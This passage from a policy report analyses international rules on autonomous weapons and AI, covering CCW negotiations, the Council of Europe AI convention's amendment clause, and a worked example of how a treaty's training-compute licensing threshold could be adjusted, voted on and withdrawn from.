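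The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward (statement reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both views have some basis. The experts have moved from listing elements to writing a whole text, and they have a date for their report, but no government has committed itself to a binding result.

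The word "elaborate" probably matters less than the lack of a commitment to a treaty. In 2017 the UN General Assembly also asked a conference to "elaborate" a text on high-seas biodiversity, but it specified that the text must be legally binding, and the conference produced the 2023 agreement.

If the parties adopted a protocol at their 2028 meeting, it could enter into force in 2029 at the earliest. At the pace of the laser protocol, it would enter into force in the second half of 2031. A reluctant government can still block the protocol by refusing to agree to the experts' report, its recommendation or the protocol itself.

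### 163 votes in New York

On 29 October 2026, less than three weeks before the conference, the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a resolution calling on the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. The General Assembly's previous, more cautious resolution had asked the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

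The 163 supporters made up 97 per cent of the votes for and against. They did not necessarily want a binding protocol, since an "instrument" can be nonbinding, and at least 35 of them are not parties to the convention. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a more useful count, taken halfway through the conference. Even if a dozen of those states had been outside the convention, the other 86 would have made up just over two thirds of its 128 parties.

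Under a two-thirds rule like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, supporters would therefore probably have won a vote on a binding mandate. Any resulting protocol would have bound Russia or the United States only if that country accepted it. This makes the veto harder to defend than one in a treaty whose changes bind every party. The best defence of the veto is that the main military powers may eventually accept a text they helped to write.

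### Leaving the forum or staying

Governments that want a treaty can negotiate one elsewhere. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process, drawing on the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Afterwards, Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people would have to go elsewhere. Governments could also use the General Assembly, which can open negotiations and adopt a treaty by majority vote. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty that way in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at a separate conference.

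The argument for leaving is that willing governments could set strict rules without their opponents' agreement. A strict treaty might also influence governments that never join, by making the weapons harder to sell or to justify to allies.

Those who want to keep the talks in the current forum cite its membership. The United States has argued that the expert group benefits from having military, technical and legal specialists in its delegations, and that its conclusions reflect agreement among very different states. Japan's government wrote in 2024 that states with advanced technology needed to take part and that it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions. 日本時事新聞 argues more directly that a treaty without China, North Korea, Russia and the United States would restrict Japan but not its neighbours' weapons.

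Recent withdrawals from the mine ban support this concern. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Governments may find it hard to keep renouncing a weapon that a hostile neighbour uses.

But staying in the forum has achieved little so far. The powers whose presence makes it valuable have used it to prevent binding rules, and even a protocol adopted by consensus would not oblige them to join. Staying makes most sense if governments treat the 2028 report as a deadline and prepare an alternative. They could use the 2027 sessions to write the strongest text that most parties support, then take it to another forum if two or three governments block it.

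A risk of such a plan is that once a group of states has a strict treaty, it may refuse a weaker protocol under the older convention, as happened in 2011. Governments that start a parallel process should decide early whether they would still accept limited rules that China, Russia and the United States were willing to join.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The convention is a new treaty on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, but no signatory had ratified it by mid-2025.

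States outside the Council of Europe may join, but few regions helped write the text. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts eleven non-member states in the negotiations, five of them Latin American. None came from Africa, South or Southeast Asia, or continental East Asia, so China was absent. Cameroon and Ghana did not join the Council of Europe's AI committee as observers until 2025, after the text was final.

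#### General duties without a threshold

The convention requires its parties to identify and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must consider how severe and likely the harm is, and assess whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. But the convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. For private companies, a party can either apply the convention's duties directly or address the risks through other appropriate measures.

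The convention has no separate category for general-purpose models, which developers train once and others then use for many tasks. It also sets no threshold of computing power or capability above which stricter duties begin. By contrast, the EU's AI Act has extra duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and a 2025 California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

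The convention's broad definition of an "artificial intelligence system" should cover most products built on a general-purpose model, but it is less clear whether it covers the model itself before anyone has built a product with it. The parties could address this through their regular conference, which may make recommendations on interpretation, much as the cybercrime committee does with its guidance notes. A recommendation could not create a binding numerical threshold. The convention also has no adjustment procedure, and it contains no figure that the parties could use one to tighten.

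AI developers may have no duty under national law to evaluate their models. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, none of which hosts a leading AI developer, only the EU legally requires companies to evaluate the models they develop. A government could probably ratify the convention without imposing that duty, because the convention lets each party choose its own measures.

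#### An amendment clause that needs everyone

Article 28 makes the treaty hard to change. A party, the conference of the parties or the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers may propose an amendment. The conference gives its opinion, and the ministers decide whether to approve the amendment. It enters into force only after every party has accepted it.

The convention can enter into force with five ratifications, but every party must accept an amendment, so if 40 states join, any one of them can stop a change by doing nothing. A separate protocol among willing parties would be a more realistic way to add rules for general-purpose models. Drafters of the next AI treaty could avoid the problem by putting technical definitions and thresholds in an annex that is easier to amend.

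### The 2018 data protection protocol

The Council of Europe has already seen the effects of a unanimity rule in updating its 1981 data protection convention, known as Convention 108. The convention was too old to deal with modern automated decisions, so governments adopted a protocol in 2018 to rewrite it. Among other changes, the protocol would give people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and rests solely on automated processing, unless someone takes their views into account. They could also ask for the reasoning behind the processing. These rights would apply to many uses of AI, such as screening loan applications, though the drafters wrote them for automated processing in general.

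Despite its name, this protocol amends the original treaty instead of adding a separate one. Convention 108 required every party to accept an amendment, and it has more than 50 parties, including Russia. The drafters foresaw that getting them all to ratify would be difficult, so they added a second way into force. After five years, the protocol could enter into force among the parties that had ratified it, provided there were at least 38.

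The five years ended in October 2023 without enough ratifications. By 2025 the protocol had a little over 30. Several EU members had still not ratified, although the EU had authorised them to do so in 2019. They probably had no objection to the protocol, since EU law already gives people similar rights. But this also meant that ratifying would have changed little at home, so ministers had little reason to find parliamentary time for it.

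The second route improved the protocol's chances, since 38 ratifications are much easier to obtain than unanimity. But it was not available until 2023, and it still depended on governments that gained little by ratifying. A lower threshold, available from the start, would have let willing parties go ahead years earlier. The protocol does allow parties to apply it provisionally until it enters into force.

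The drafters also tried to make later amendments easier. Under the revised text, the Committee of Ministers could decide unanimously that a particular amendment would enter into force after three years unless a party objected. That would introduce tacit acceptance into the data protection convention, but governments cannot use this procedure until the 2018 protocol is in force. The AI convention, adopted in 2024, has no equivalent.

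## A worked example of a limit on AI training

Suppose a future AI treaty, unlike the Council of Europe's, sets a numerical limit and requires each party to license any training run that uses more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and researchers usually give the total in FLOP. The limit comes from California's 2025 law on frontier models, and the times for changing it come from the environmental treaties described earlier.

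The treaty counts operations because governments have to decide on a licence before training begins. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer to limit what a model can do, but their draft treaty limits operations because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) explains that most proposals do the same because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and because the chips come from a concentrated supply chain, which makes their use easier to monitor.

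Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so the parties have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same level of capability.

### How far the limit slips during each procedure

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on one scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. It estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, or by a factor of 6^(m/12) over m months. If training a model takes 10^26 operations when a government proposes a lower limit, training an equally capable model would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. If the old limit still applied, a developer could train that model without a licence.

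A second measure, the time horizon, comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

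| Route and precedent | Period counted | Months | Computation needed falls by a factor of | Limit that would cover the same models | Time horizons grow by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment, Montreal Protocol | Minimum notice and waiting period | 12 | 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 10 |
| Annex listing, Basel Convention | Proposal to legal effect | 17 | 13 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 26 |
| Amendment, Kigali | Adoption to entry into force | 26.5 | 52 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 160 |
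| Separate treaty, high-seas agreement | Adoption to entry into force | 31 | 102 | 9.8 × 10^23 | 390 |

The first two rows include the time from proposal to adoption, but the last two leave out years of negotiation. The table omits reinterpretation because the parties can't interpret "10^26" as a smaller number. They could still agree on which operations count towards the total, such as those a developer uses to refine a model after its initial training.

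The last two columns measure overlapping things, so multiplying them would be a mistake. Time horizons grow partly because of the same improvements in method and partly because developers use more computation.

Even by the fastest route in the table, a limit that is right on the day the parties propose it would be out of date by the time it took effect. If they revise the limit every year by a twelve-month procedure, each figure is a year old when it takes effect and two years old when the next one replaces it. To cover the same models throughout, they would have to divide the original limit by 36, to about 2.8 × 10^24. For much of that time, developers would also need licences for weaker models that worried nobody.

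A shorter procedure would reduce this problem. The Montreal Protocol's two six-month periods suit factories that need time to change equipment. An AI treaty could require two months' notice of a proposal and a two-month wait after adoption. The computation needed would fall by a factor of only about 1.8 in that time. Governments could keep up if their laws referred to the treaty's current limit, as British shipping law does for MARPOL. Scholefield and colleagues report that one group of researchers proposed reviewing the threshold at least once a year, and another argued for revising it as often as "every couple of months".

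### How reliable are these trends?

The sixfold figure is a central estimate in a range from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues had enough data on only three families of models, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, to estimate how capability rises with computation. The annual gains for these families were about 4, 5 and 20 times. Over the high-seas agreement's 31 months, a fourfold annual gain would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 36, and a twentyfold gain by about 2,300. The estimate also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, which Ho and colleagues could not test with their data.

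METR's doubling time looks more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and it changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The time horizons themselves were less certain, since they could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong.

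Neither trend has to continue. Ho and colleagues note that slower growth in computation could slow gains in capabilities, while AI systems that help with research could speed up improvements in method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of capabilities began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024. Negotiators who had extrapolated from the previous two years would have underestimated later progress.

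The starting figure may already be too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. Our invented treaty would not have required a licence for any of these models.

Anthropic has moved away from that figure. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the company called 10^26 a starting point when it supported the California law and has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). At a sixfold annual gain, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of progress. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He said regulators should also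 consider what a model can do.

Some readers took the disclosure as bad news for any agreement based on computation. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that developers might soon train dangerous models on chips that nobody monitors. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities need, and that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov's point is a good reason to keep a limit, but it also means the parties need evidence about particular capabilities to choose the right figure.

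Scholefield and colleagues found that the starting thresholds in published treaty proposals range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a factor of 10,000. A treaty that began with the highest threshold and lowered it sixfold a year would reach the lowest in just over five years. Negotiators should therefore spend at least as much effort on the procedure for changing the limit as on the first number.

### Articles, annex and adjustable figures

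No published draft follows the division below. It is an inference from how the Montreal Protocol and the Basel Convention work.

| Part of the treaty | What it would contain | How the parties would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | The duty to license, inspection powers, voting rules, permitted measures, and the highest and lowest possible limits | Amendment and ratification |
| Adjustable schedule | The current limit, the rules for counting operations, and exemptions | A vote that binds every party |
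| Annex | Application forms, reporting formats and security standards for the data that companies submit | Tacit acceptance, with a right to opt out |

The counting rules need the same procedure as the limit because they can change its effect just as much. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training and 4 × 10^25 to refine it, the run needs a licence only if both stages count. Researchers disagree about whether they should. The rules also have to cover companies that refine a model someone else trained, and computation used to generate training data. Exemptions belong in the schedule too, since a broad one, such as for medical research, could exempt as many training runs from licensing as a higher limit would.

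The articles would allow adjustments only within a range, so that each parliament knew the highest and lowest limits it was agreeing to. If the range ran from 10^26 down to 10^23 and the parties lowered the limit sixfold each year, they would reach the bottom in just under four years and would then need an amendment to go lower. A wider range would last longer, but parliaments would have to approve limits whose effects they cannot yet judge.

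The articles should also permit more than one measure, because an adjustment cannot introduce a new one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but objects that pretraining loss does not capture the later stage, in which developers teach a model to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss alone would encourage developers to put more effort into that stage. If the articles authorised limits based on operations, loss and test results, the parties could change the balance between these measures without ratification.

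### If a leading AI state opts out

Turkey's 13-month delay in joining the plastic waste rules probably did limited harm, because other governments could still control their own shipments. The same delay could defeat a limit on AI training. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Thirteen months would be long enough for a state in second place to overtake the leader.

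If most parties cut the limit sixfold and one leading state opted out, developers there could use six times as much computation as their competitors before needing a licence. Other governments would have good reason to opt out as well. Harm from a dangerous model could also spread beyond the country where it was trained, because people elsewhere can copy the model or use it over the internet.

An opt-out is tolerable if the licences mainly protect a country's own residents from unreliable products, because each government then gains from licensing even if its neighbours don't. But if the licences are meant to stop anyone from training a model that could cause a global disaster, a single leading state outside the new limit may defeat it. Scher and colleagues, who want to prevent such training, estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about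 six months.

Trade restrictions could discourage states from opting out, as they do under the Basel Convention and the Montreal Protocol. The obvious restriction would be on AI chips. It would work against a state that has to import chips, but much less well against one that designs them or controls who may buy them.

### Votes that a leading state might accept

An adjustment that binds everyone would close this gap, but a leading state may refuse to join a treaty that allows one. Most parties would have no company near the limit, so they could vote to lower it with almost no effect on themselves. The leading state would be giving others control over a technology that matters to its economy and armed forces. The American campaign against the shipping charge suggests that such a government may resist even a procedure with an opt-out. Finke expects governments' views of the risks and benefits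 of AI to change faster than in most policy areas, which would make them more eager to keep their freedom.

The Montreal Protocol's double majority is a possible compromise. A change to the limit would need two thirds of all votes, including a majority of the leading AI states and a majority of the rest. The size of the leading group would largely determine who has a veto. If it had two members, a majority would mean both, so either could block a change, whereas in a group of three, two members could outvote the third. The United States and China might therefore prefer a group of two, and other governments a group of three.

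The treaty would need a measurable test for membership of the leading group, such as a minimum share of the world's AI chips, with regular updates. Weighting votes by the number of chips would be simpler, but it would have the same fault as the Montreal Protocol's original rule. If approval required the support of states holding half of the world's chips, a state with more than half could block any change on its own.

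A veto over changes also favours states that want a looser limit. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a state that blocks any change for a year gains roughly as much as it would from a sixfold increase in the limit. Giving each side a veto is therefore fair only if the limit automatically falls in step with efficiency gains.

### A limit that falls automatically

The articles could include a formula that automatically lowers the limit every six months in line with measured gains in efficiency, unless both majorities vote to stop it. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, the limit would be about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. A parliament could see this path before ratifying, so its consent would be better informed than consent to an open-ended power.

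The formula could use the wrong rate. If the treaty assumed a sixfold annual gain and the true gain were fourfold, the limit after three years would be less than a third of what it needed to be. If the true gain were twentyfold, the limit would be about 37 times too high. Measuring the rate regularly would reduce the error, but AI companies usually keep their training computation secret for competitive reasons. The parties would have to require companies to report it confidentially, and a company that wanted a high limit would have a reason to understate its progress.

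A formula also needs a lower bound. Falling sixfold a year, the limit would reach 10^22 operations in a little over five years. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform that many operations in around a week. Licensing at that level would cover many small companies and university laboratories. The parties might decide that the risk justifies this, but they should decide it by vote rather than leave it to a formula their predecessors wrote.

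### Emergency limits

Sometimes even four months will be too long to wait, for example if tests show that a new training method makes much smaller runs dangerous. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can block approval.

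This arrangement is sensible because an official can act at once but cannot make lasting rules alone. In the example treaty, an emergency limit confirmed by both majorities would stay in force until an ordinary adjustment replaced it, for at most six months. With at least three states in the leading group, the state whose company caused the alarm could not end the limit by itself.

A developer could postpone a training run for 30 days, so governments would have to hold the confirmation vote within that time and not wait for the next regular meeting. The official should also be unable to issue the same measure again after it lapses, since repeated renewals would avoid the vote. Each party would need a national law that allowed its regulator to halt a run already under way.

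### Revision and exit in the published drafts

The November 2025 draft and the July 2026 paper handle later changes very differently.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the limit | The technical body acts, subject to an American or Chinese veto | A new organisation proposes conditions for raising it, and the parties must agree |
| Review | A conference every three years | A decision after five years |
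| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | Four months |

Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a run would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Amendments to the articles would take effect as soon as the executive council agreed to them. Other parties could recommend amendments but would have no vote, so a change could bind them without their ratification or even their support. That goes well beyond the adjustment procedure in the Montreal Protocol. Two governments can act quickly if they agree, and the draft allows the council to expand, but as written it gives other states little reason to regard the council's decisions as legitimate.

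Finke focuses mainly on when governments should relax a limit. None of the arms control and environmental agreements Finke surveyed sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Finke therefore proposes that the new organisation spend the first five years working out what would make further AI development safe enough. Its conditions would have to address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.

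Over those five years, a fixed limit would become less restrictive without anyone deciding to loosen it. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of almost 7,800. Finke accepts that a cap on computation does not stop progress, because methods and data continue to improve. Scher and colleagues try to slow those improvements by restricting research into more efficient training. If that worked, the parties would have to lower the limit less often. But a few researchers with ordinary computers are much harder to detect than a large data centre, according to the draft's own commentary.

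Finke's agreement ends after five years unless the parties agree on conditions or an extension, so a government that wants it to end can refuse to agree. Companies could prepare large training runs for the day it expires. Finke suggests that the agreement of a chosen subset of parties could be enough to continue it, which would reduce the risk that a single refusal ends it. A treaty with no end date would instead continue until governments agree to change it or leave.

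The two notice periods protect different states. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement starting to build a data centre large enough to match the leaders. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so Finke would let a party leave in the same time to avoid being overtaken. Scher and colleagues want to protect everyone else from the departing state. During its 12 months' notice, that state would have to give up its large groups of AI chips or make them unusable. After leaving, it could still face sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence.

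A licensing treaty would probably need a notice period between these two. If adjustments took effect after two months, a state that lost a vote and gave notice at once would be bound by the new limit for two months under Finke's rule and ten months under the other. The shorter period makes majority voting easier for a leading state to accept, but gives other states less time to respond. Six months' notice would be a reasonable compromise, particularly if licences and inspections continued to apply to any training run that began before the state left.

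Both drafts let a state withdraw because of "extraordinary events", a phrase from arms control treaties. Each government decides for itself which events qualify, and other states may disagree. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many parties still do not recognise its withdrawal. An AI treaty could give examples, such as a rival outside the treaty training a model above the limit, and require the departing state to show its evidence to the other parties when it gives notice.
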